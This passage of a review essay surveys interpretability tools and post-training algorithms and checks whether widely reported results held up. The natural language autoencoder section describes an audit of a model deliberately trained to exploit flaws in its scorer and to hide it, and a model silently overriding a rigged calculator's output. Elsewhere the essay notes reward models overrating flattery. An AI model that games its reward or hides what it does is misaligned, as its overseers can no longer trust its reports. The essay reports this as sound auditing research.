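The main failure took longer to find. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) repeated Anthropic's comparison and found that most of the 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model were not specific to it. The L1 penalty that makes active features look too weak can also shrink a shared feature's direction to zero in one model, so the feature appears to belong only to the other. Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, a variant of OpenAI's TopK, mostly solved this, and most of the remaining chat-only features were genuine. A psychologist who had read only the 2024 note could easily have built a study on features that post-training did not create.

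### Transcoders and attribution graphs

SAE features are also hard to use for explaining a computation. Each layer of a transformer contains a block of neurons called an MLP, which turns one list of activations into another. An SAE can describe both lists, but to find out how a feature in the first produces one in the second, researchers still have to trace it through thousands of neurons whose effects depend on the input.

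*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trains a sparse network, called a transcoder, to predict an MLP's output from its input. Researchers can then replace the MLP with the transcoder and follow the connections between its features. Anthropic's attribution graphs of March 2025 used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to all later ones. This keeps the graph small when several layers work on the same feature. The graph shows which features contributed to the answer to a single prompt, and by how much.

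Its best-known result is that Claude 3.5 Haiku, given a line ending in "grab it", represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme to end the next line before writing any of that line. This was evidence that the model plans ahead, even though it produces one token at a time.

The graph describes the imitation, however, and a good imitation can reach the same output in another way. Anthropic explored this in August 2025 in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, where even a transcoder for the absolute value of a number could depart from the true mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, has a clearer example. Its authors built a tiny model by hand to compute

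$$(a \text{ XOR } b)\ \text{AND}\ (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

where each input is +1 or −1 and XOR means that exactly one of the two is +1. The model works in two steps. Its first layer has four neurons:

$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1)\qquad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$
$$g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1)\qquad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The second layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

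The cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output perfectly without using a second-layer feature. It had learned a lookup table in the first layer, including one feature for each of the four inputs that make the expression true. Anyone reading its graph would wrongly conclude that the model looks up the answer in one step. An ordinary transcoder, trained layer by layer, found both steps.

This happens because the training loss adds only a small penalty for shortcuts from early layers. The penalty depends on the combined length of all of a feature's output directions, so a feature that is already active can write to more layers with little increase in the penalty. Four directions of length 1 have a combined length of $\sqrt{1+1+1+1}=2$, whereas the lengths for four separate features with one such direction each would add up to 4.

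The same thing may happen in real models. When Gemma 2 2B completes the MIT software licence, ordinary transcoders show general grammar features for lists of verbs working alongside some memorised text. The cross-layer version shows only memorisation. Nobody knows the true mechanism in Gemma, so the cross-layer version could be correct, and the tiny model has only 16 possible inputs. The post came out of a one-week project. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* appeared in the ICML 2026 listings months after forum readers first saw the warning.

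### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI tried to avoid imitations by training a model that is itself easier to understand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

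They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they deleted as much of the model as possible while keeping its performance. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and a later layer copies that information to the end of the text.

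A circuit for counting brackets passed a harder test, because it let researchers correctly predict a mistake. The circuit averages over the text so far, so a very long list should dilute the count and make the model close the wrong number of brackets. The model made that mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models, which rules the method out for the largest models. The circuits produced by the deletion step can also be misleading. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a replication posted on LessWrong, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. It then tested the deletion step on a nonsensical task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's name. A language model would have no reason to do this,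 but deletion still produced a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 parts.

If researchers can delete any parts of a model they like, they can create behaviour that the original model never had. The critic deleted parts by setting them to zero, while Gao and colleagues fixed them at their average values, which may give more faithful circuits. The criticism also applies only to the deletion step, so sparse training may still be a good idea.

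### Activation oracles

All these methods leave people with features or circuits to interpret. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. This model, the oracle, starts as a copy of the model under study. The researchers insert the activations into the oracle's computation at placeholder tokens, then ask a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The oracle's roughly one million training examples include questions about a chatbot's instructions, yes-or-no classifications, and guessing the text before or after the point where the activations came from.

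In one test, models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On three of four such tasks, it matched or beat every competing method, including those that only talk to the model.

Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracle to express uncertainty, so it also answers even when it is only guessing, and it frequently guessed wrong. Even a right answer can mislead, because activations contain a lot of information about the surrounding text, and an oracle may reconstruct that text and answer from it, as any reader could. The secret-word test guards against this, since the word never appears in the text, but many tests don't. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), published six months after the original paper, gives this as one reason oracles are hard to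 evaluate. It also found faults in one of the training datasets and in the text-guessing task, and proposed replacements for parts of the recipe.

### Natural language autoencoders

Training an oracle on questions requires examples where researchers already know the answer. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), the pair of describing and rebuilding models from Anthropic's May 2026 paper, doesn't. Its training only minimises the error in the rebuilt activation $h$:

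$$\lVert h-\mathrm{rebuild}(\mathrm{describe}(h))\rVert^2$$

NLAs are scored by reconstruction error, as SAEs are, but with a paragraph of text in place of the list of features. This measure doesn't require the text to make sense. Early runs by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sometimes ended up producing garbled text that the second model could still decode. They avoided this by first training both models on summaries written by Claude and by penalising large departures from that starting point. The finished NLAs explained 60 to 80% of the variance.

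The most useful NLA result came from an audit with a known answer. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find the cause of the model's odd preferences, one of which was for chocolate in recipes. Agents with an NLA could do this without seeing any training data. SAEs did not help reliably in any version of the test. They revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the preferences.

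The NLA had an advantage here because it started as a copy of the misbehaving model and so already contained what that model had learned, while an SAE starts from scratch. The advantage is fair, since an auditor could do the same with a real model, but the test doesn't show that descriptions in words are better in general. Agents that could search only the model's initial training data did well without an NLA.

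NLAs also produce false claims. A description of a text about Korean royal records may mention a king or a book that the text does not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training. General themes were more often right than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often right than isolated ones. Claims about the text can be checked against the text itself, but auditors want claims about what the model is "thinking", which are harder to check.

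### The older methods in 2026

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked some of these claims with older tools. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 used a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer and relied on it. An attribution graph built from SAE features supported this, with a feature for "ends in 91" active before the calculator returned anything.

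Anthropic also used SAEs for the system card of Opus 4.6, the report it published with the model. The main drawback of SAEs in an audit is volume, since a long conversation can produce millions of feature activations. In June 2026, Anthropic introduced a turn-averaged version, which gives an auditor one set of features to read for each turn instead of one for each token. The researchers compared it with an ordinary SAE on Qwen 2.5 7B, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Given the features of one turn, Claude picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time with the new version and 95% with the ordinary one. Asked which set of features described a turn more completely, it chose the new version's 77% of the time.

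Ordinary features often contain exact words from the turn, which makes the turn easy to identify but helps little in understanding what happened in it. In one example, a chatbot claimed that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary features were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

Researchers were still learning how to read features from cross-layer transcoders. In May 2026, Anthropic described two features that both seemed to mean "green". Only one changed the model's answer about the colour of grass; the other was about colour codes. Claude Opus 4.7 then tried to pick out the influential feature in each of ten groups of similar-looking features, and was scored on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5. Given the usual examples of text that activates each feature, it scored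 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding the words each feature promotes and the later features it connects to improved the score to 0.355.

Outside Anthropic, researchers were applying the older methods to new kinds of model. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) applied cross-layer transcoders to image recognition. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs in an image generator with transcoders, and the generator still produced much the same pictures. In May, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced both NLA tools and more SAEs on Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring features.

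### Replacement or accumulation?

On this evidence, interpretability methods have mostly accumulated rather than replaced one another. The clearest case of replacement is Google DeepMind's 2025 decision to stop trying to improve SAEs, and even then the team kept them as a tool. That decision is a much bigger concern for a newcomer hoping to publish a better SAE than for one who wants to use an existing SAE to study a model.

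This evidence is selective, though, because a search for 2026 papers that use transcoders will find some even if most researchers have stopped using them. Counting announcements can understate how much older methods are still used. For example, the RSS Parrot feed's one-line summary of the NLA paper mentions only translating Claude's internal state into language, and omits the SAE features that the researchers used to check their results.

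A better measure of turnover would count the methods used in a fixed set of publications, such as every safety audit that the large labs release with a new model. It would include only methods that the auditors used to reach a conclusion, and leave out those they only compared or tried to improve. If NLAs are replacing SAEs, the share of audits that rely on SAEs should fall towards zero over the next two or three years. If that share holds steady while NLAs spread, the field is adding tools rather than replacing them. A falling share could also mean that auditors are following fashion, so the count would need to be paired with an experiment. Separate teams would audit the same models for planted faults, some using only the older tools and others only the newer ones.

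## How quickly post-training methods replace one another

Old interpretability tools survive partly because a safety team can use several on the same model. But a company has to settle on one way of training the model it releases, so new post-training methods ought to replace old ones faster. The names have changed quickly, with PPO the usual choice in 2022, DPO by 2024 and GRPO in 2025. By the middle of 2026, several companies had also added a stage called on-policy distillation.

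The methods have more in common than the names suggest, because most of them rest on the policy gradient. The model writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the answer gets an advantage $A$, which is how much better it was than expected, and training moves the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the answer. A positive advantage $A$ makes the answer more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely. The methods differ mainly in where $A$ comes from and how much they let the model change.

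### Human feedback, a reward model and PPO

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2022 to turn a text predictor into an assistant. People can't score millions of answers, so developers first train a reward model to imitate their choices. Given a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the reward model learns scores $r$ that minimise

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

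Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. If two answers score 2 and 1, the model predicts that people prefer the first 73% of the time.

Developers then train the language model to get high scores without moving too far from the model they started with, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

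The KL divergence is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. Without a penalty on this divergence, the model tends to produce answers that the reward model overrates, such as long or flattering ones.

The algorithm for the second step was usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which dates from 2017. PPO trains another network, the critic, to forecast the reward from the text so far. The advantage of a token then depends on how the forecast changes after it, so a good proof with a mistake in the last line can get credit for the earlier lines. PPO also limits each update. With $\rho_t$ as a token's new probability divided by its old one, it maximises the average of

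$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token with a positive advantage gains nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%.

RLHF with PPO takes a lot of memory. The critic alone roughly doubles the memory needed for training, according to *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026). RLHF also has to run the reward model and the starting model. PPO was the standard method for about a year after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and probably for longer inside the large companies, which publish less about their training.

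### Direct preference optimisation

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers could skip the reward model. The RLHF objective has a known best solution, in which each answer's probability under the starting model is multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

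Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the reward model's loss subtracts one score from the other. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

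Before training, both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the loss with $\beta=0.1$ falls only to 0.626, so training still pushes the two probabilities apart strongly. A larger $\beta$ would weaken that push sooner and keep the model closer to its starting point.

DPO needs no reward model, critic or new answers during training, which appealed to academics with only a few graphics processors. Its weakness is that the preference pairs are fixed in advance, so the model gets no feedback on mistakes it starts making during training. DPO was the usual choice for open models from late 2023 through 2024, and Meta used it for Llama 3.

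Variants came quickly. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) lists 19 of them, all dated 2024. SimPO, for example, drops the starting model from the loss and divides each log-probability by the answer's length.

### GRPO and answers a program can check

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check an answer, so developers need neither a reward model nor people comparing answers. DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) for mathematics in February 2024. It drops PPO's critic as well. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage comes from comparing its reward with the others:

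$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433\approx1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433\approx-0.58$. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation gives 1.5 and −0.5.) Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training discourages a wrong answer's sound first steps along with its mistake.

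The original GRPO kept PPO's clipping and the KL penalty. It became prominent in January 2025, when DeepSeek used it to train R1, and it spread quickly. By September, *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of agents that search and write reports, found that most of the recent papers used GRPO as their main algorithm.

### The revisions of 2025

Without the division by the standard deviation, one of the four advantages in the example is 0.75 and the other three are −0.25. This changes only the size of the update for a single question, but across many questions it changes which ones influence the update most. The table gives the average size of an advantage, ignoring its sign, when the model writes 16 answers to each question.

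| Right answers out of 16 | With the division | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 |

With the division, a question that the model gets right only once in 16 attempts, or 15 times in 16, has 48% of the influence of one it gets right half the time. Without the division, it has 23%. The extra weight may not help, even on hard questions, because a single success may be a lucky guess, and the model has little left to learn from a question it gets right 15 times.

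Dr. GRPO, which Zichen Liu and colleagues proposed in March 2025, drops the division. GRPO also averages over the tokens of each answer, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token of a 100-token one. A model can therefore reduce the penalty per token by making its wrong answers longer. Dr. GRPO changes this too, dividing by the same constant for every answer.

DAPO, also from March 2025, deals with the last row of the table. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the computing time is wasted, so DAPO discards the question and draws another. It also averages over all the tokens in the batch and drops the KL penalty. It raises the upper clipping limit because a 20% limit lets a token's probability rise only from 1% to 1.2% in one update, which makes it hard for the model to learn anything new.

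In July 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team published GSPO, which clips whole answers rather than tokens. Its ratio is

$$s=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

If one token in a 100-token answer becomes half as likely and the rest stay the same, that token's ratio is 0.5 but $s$ is 0.993. This difference matters most in mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. An update can change which part they use, which makes single-token probabilities fluctuate sharply.

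GRPO remained the usual name, but other researchers adopted parts of these three methods. Hou and colleagues, for example, use "standard GRPO" to mean a version with a higher upper clipping limit. Two papers that both report using GRPO may therefore have trained their models differently, and a newcomer can check by comparing their equations. Even specialists find this tedious because each paper describes its changes to GRPO in its own notation. *UNIPO* (2026) presents a tool for viewing the objectives side by side. In one of its use cases, a hypothetical researcher can't decide between DAPO and Dr. GRPO and ends up planning a hybrid.

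People who think peer review is too slow could cite 2025 as evidence. *Nature* published the reviewed R1 paper eight months after the preprint, and all three revisions were already out by then.

### What open-weight models used in late 2026

GRPO was still in use in 2026, but often as one stage of a longer process. DeepSeek released its V4 models in April and posted the report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on arXiv in June. The company used GRPO to train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then used on-policy distillation to train one student model from more than ten specialists. Distillation replaced the company's earlier mixed reinforcement learning stage, which trained one model on all kinds of task together.

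The student writes an answer, and the specialist for that kind of task supplies the probabilities it would have given to each token. Training then reduces the KL divergence between student and specialists, weighted by importance:

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_{E_i}\big)$$

Comparing the two models word by word gives the student more information than a single mark for the whole answer. Suppose that at some point the student gives words A and B a probability of 0.5 each, while the specialist gives them 0.9 and 0.1. If the student wrote A, comparing the models on that word alone gives $\log(0.9/0.5)=0.59$, which encourages A. If it wrote B, the result is $\log(0.1/0.5)=-1.61$, which discourages B. These numbers can replace the advantage in an ordinary policy-gradient update. DeepSeek found that this method, which takes less computation, was noisy and often made training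 unstable, so it compares the specialist and the student on every word in the vocabulary.

Other companies soon described the same two stages. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), from July, describes merging twelve specialists by training a model solely to reduce its distance from them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), also from July, presents a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to third-party research notes on *Kimi K3*, Moonshot trained nine experts for different domains and levels of reasoning effort, then merged them by on-policy distillation. In August, *Motif 3* (2026) reported merging seven specialists, six of them trained with GRPO, using the less computationally demanding version that DeepSeek had rejected. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, describes merging only two, one for reasoning and agentic tasks, where a model acts over many steps with tools,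 and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation. How much of the second expert's behaviour survives the merger is an important question for research on safety training.

Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, trained earlier versions with GRPO but returned to using a critic for GLM-5.2, which was meant for agentic tasks that can run for hundreds of steps. GRPO has to wait for the slowest answer in each group, and by then the model has changed since it wrote the fastest one. Some environments also allow only one attempt. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* adds that the team cut long attempts into pieces, which made them hard to average. Z.ai therefore switched to a form of PPO that learns from one attempt at a time. Hou and colleagues, two of whom worked on it as Z.ai interns, call it single-rollout asynchronous optimisation (SAO). They train the critic on a lot of data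 beforehand and update it twice for every update of the main model, because a poor critic gives inaccurate advantage estimates.

Someone who skipped PPO in 2025 as obsolete would have had to learn it in 2026. The next revision, *Li²SAO* (October 2026), also borrowed from GRPO. It addresses the problem of the untrained critic and, as its full title indicates, uses group comparisons to help the critic get started.

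Published reports can't always show which post-training methods the newest models use. SemiAnalysis notes that GLM-5.3, from August, has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all its gains come from post-training. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from October, is K3 with much more post-training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* mentions joint reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains but doesn't name an algorithm. This sounds closer to the approach DeepSeek gave up than to merging specialists. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, rightly warned readers to treat Moonshot's post as a launch post rather than a technical report.

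On-policy distillation is already producing variants, as DPO did. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites at least eight papers on the method from 2026. Another paper from November, *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026), compares on-policy distillation with the mixed reinforcement learning it replaced at DeepSeek.

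### Do the newer methods win under equal conditions?

Researchers who introduce a method usually choose the model and data they test it on, so results are hard to compare across papers. Li wrote one program for 51 algorithms and used it for about 240 training runs, keeping the data, the optimiser and the family of models the same. The main test was GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

Li found that none of the 19 other preference methods was significantly better than plain DPO. Li ran each method five times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. DPO averaged 49.8% and the best variant, ORPO, averaged 53.9%, but the p-value for that difference was 0.013, above the threshold of 0.0026 that Li used to allow for 19 comparisons. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was worse, averaging 38.2%.

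This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Li says the study had an 80% chance of detecting differences as small as 1 point. But with five runs per method and the study's significance threshold, a difference would have to exceed three standard deviations to be detected that reliably, or about 7 points given DPO's variation between runs. A software bug also gave the runs their data in the same order, and for 12 of the 20 methods, all five runs ended with exactly the same loss. Yet the results table shows some variation in accuracy for every method, which is hard to reconcile with identical runs. The safe conclusion is that no variant is better by a wide margin. ORPO's lead may also come from the ordinary training on correct answers that it includes, which alone scored 54.4% in Li's main comparison.

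The ranking also changed with model size. At 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO came first with 58.0% and SimPO came last among the working methods that had finished training. At 7 billion, where Li lacked the resources to run GRPO, SimPO came first with 85.8% and ordinary training on correct answers came last with 76.4%, hardly better than no extra training. Much of this reversal comes from Li's strict scoring, which requires the answer in a set format. Under lenient scoring, SimPO loses 4.9 points and ordinary training gains 3.9, leaving them almost level at about 81% and 80%.

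At 1.5 billion parameters, the best and worst of five methods were 19 points apart on GSM8K but only half a point apart on a harder mathematics test. Psychologists have seen a similar pattern in training programmes that improve scores only on the practised test.

Li's study provides little evidence about the 2025 revisions, since it doesn't include DAPO or Dr. GRPO. GSPO scored far lower than ordinary GRPO, 39.6% against 58.0%. However, the GSPO score comes from the first of three passes through the data, on a small model without the mixture-of-experts design that GSPO was meant for.

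*TIER* (2026) compares DAPO with ordinary GRPO and a version that normalises rewards over the whole batch, all on the same 8-billion-parameter model with the same rewards. DAPO learned fastest and the batch version reached the highest reward, but all three ended with high rewards. These are training rewards, which may not carry over to new tasks.

Researchers have compared PPO and GRPO more often, usually as a side experiment in a paper about something else:

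- In *AgentArk* (2026), PPO was ahead in six of eight comparisons, but never by more than 0.7 points.
- In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026), GRPO got 66.9% of software calls right in a multilingual test, and PPO 58.4%.
- In *Debate as Reward* (2026), GRPO produced research ideas that scored higher for novelty and effectiveness, while PPO's scored slightly higher for feasibility.

Neither method does better in every setting, and the researchers in each of these papers had little reason to tune the method that did worse. The 2025 survey similarly concludes that PPO is steadier on long, noisy tasks, but that the two methods often reach comparable final quality.

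Hou and colleagues report much larger gains. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, GRPO reached 84.2% before its training collapsed after about 160 steps. Adding one component of SAO, which ignores any token whose probability has changed too much since the model wrote it, raised the score to 93.5%. The full method, with its critic and single attempts, reached 97.3%. On the other three mathematics tests, ignoring those tokens added 8 to 16 points and everything else added about 4. Most of the improvement therefore came from a stricter limit on change, the part of SAO most similar to PPO's clipping in 2017.

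### What a newcomer can learn once

| Method | What makes an output more likely | What limits the change |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | Reward model's score, compared with the critic's forecast | Clipping, KL penalty to the starting model |
| DPO | A person preferred it to another answer | Comparison with the starting model, scaled by $\beta$ |
| GRPO (2024) | Reward above the group's average | Clipping, KL penalty to the starting model |
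| DAPO | Reward above the group's average | Clipping with a higher upper limit |
| SAO | Reward, compared with the critic's forecast | Ignoring tokens that have changed too much |
| On-policy distillation | A specialist finds it more likely than the student does | Distance from the specialists |

Every method in the table builds on the policy gradient. Even DPO's gradient raises the log-probability of one answer and lowers that of another, although the answers come from a fixed dataset.

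Limits on how much training changes the model are just as persistent, but newer methods measure the change from a different version of the model. RLHF and DPO keep the model close to the one training started from. DAPO and SAO mainly limit how far it moves from the version that generated the answers, and many such steps can add up to a large change. *Motif 3* omits the penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a safety researcher, this change matters more than most of the new names, because the starting model may have had good behaviors that the reward doesn't measure.

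Errors in the reward have also persisted through every change of method. A reward model can overrate flattery. A program that checks only the final number will reward a lucky guess, and Li's strict scoring rewarded neat formatting. For tasks that no program can check, DeepSeek-V4 uses the model itself to grade answers against written criteria, and trains it to grade better. DeepSeek reports that this is robust and needs few human judgements. But if the model misses a certain kind of flaw when grading, it may also tend to write answers with that flaw.

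A newcomer can read a new post-training paper by asking where the advantage comes from, what limits how much the model changes and how the reward could be wrong. That is a reason to wait for peer review if the goal is to understand the field. Someone about to train a model for long agentic tasks has more reason to read preprints, because GRPO's collapse after 160 steps would have ruined the project and the remedy was in a preprint from July 2026.

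Researchers don't yet know how much performance they give up by using last year's method. Finding out would require training the same large model with PPO, the 2024 version of GRPO, its 2025 revisions and SAO, with equal computing time and equal tuning effort for each. The researchers would need to choose the tests in advance, include tasks unlike the training data, and repeat each run often enough to detect a difference of 2 or 3 points. Li's whole study cost about $705 in computing time, but this comparison on a model the size of a leading open-weight one would cost far more than most universities can afford. It will probably have to come from one of the companies that sell the models.

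## Have widely reported results held up?

Newcomers who have found the current methods still have to decide which results to believe. They usually hear first about a paper's headline result, which people repeat widely and often without its conditions. Researchers who publish on the web trust readers to correct such claims soon after release. Those who favour peer review reply that the claim has already spread by then, and that fewer people see the correction.

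This section examines four cases from 2025: reinforcement learning on mathematics, Apple's puzzles for reasoning models, a side effect of training called emergent misalignment, and a trial of AI coding tools. All became public before peer review, and other researchers have had about a year and a half or more to check them.

### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

In early 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, several groups reported that extra reinforcement learning made small models much better at mathematics. Much of the evidence came from AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, so each additional correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points to a model's score.

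In April, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, showed how easily chance can produce such a gain. Answers are partly random, so the same model scores differently each time. DeepSeek's R1-Distill 1.5B, the starting point for many of these projects, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. If two teams each ran this model once, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of

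$$4.8\times\sqrt{2}\approx 6.8$$

A second team that changed nothing would still see a "gain" of at least 6.8 points about one time in six. Running the same test on a different computer cluster also moved some scores by up to 8 points.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then used the same software to retest 17 models trained by reinforcement learning. They averaged ten runs on the small tests and three on the larger ones. The table lists four of these models, each below the model it was trained from, with accuracy in percent. MATH-500 is an older set of 500 problems.

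| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (start) | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (start) | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |

The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points, but none of these held up, whereas DeepScaleR's improvement did. The models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 12 to 15 points on MATH-500 but almost nothing on AIME 2025, whose problems were too new to be in their training data.

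*A Sober Look* also overstates its own result. Its abstract calls the gains from reinforcement learning modest, and a caption says they are not meaningful, but the table beside it shows some models gaining 15 points. The text says Open Reasoner Zero beats its rival on all six tests, but the table shows it losing one, 31.6% to 34.9%. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) lists the paper as published at the 2025 Conference on Language Modeling, so it had passed peer review by the end of that year.

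### Random rewards

Many of these gains came from Alibaba's Qwen models, and a preprint of 12 June 2025 found that one of them improved even when its training rewards were random or wrong. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, but rewarded answers at random instead of checking them. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points. Random and incorrect rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse.

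Shao and colleagues meant this as a warning about research that tests only Qwen. They suspected that training was bringing out habits the model already had, such as writing a solution as a computer program without running it. Qwen did this in 65% of its answers before training and in about 90% or more afterwards. Answers written this way were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. This habit can't explain the whole gain of 21.4 points, though. If both accuracy rates stayed the same, writing every answer as a program would raise overall accuracy by only 11.5 points, to 60.9%.

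Another possible explanation is that the reported starting score was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular reinforcement-learning papers with official figures or standardised tests of the same models, and found that most papers had understated them. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, about 15 points more than Shao and colleagues. Starting from 64.3%, rewards assigned by coin toss would add only 6.5 points and correct rewards 14.2.

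This subtraction mixes two ways of testing, and a better test might have raised the scores after training too. The audit compared published numbers and did not retest the trained models. It also isn't independent of *A Sober Look*, because Prabhu is an author of both. But Shao's own team supplied good evidence for the audit. They reported in a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that adding irrelevant text to the question raised the MATH-500 score by 19.4 points without any training.

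The audit came quickly, and the gains it quotes differ slightly from those in the June preprint, apparently because they come from an earlier draft. A co-author's post on Interconnects, *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, gives a third set of figures, including a 15.8-point gain for random rewards.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (July 2025) and got the same pattern on MATH-500. They then checked whether Qwen had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so 3.8% of the time. Neither model reproduced any problem this way on a test released in May 2025. Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, where correct rewards steadily improved its performance and random ones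 did not.

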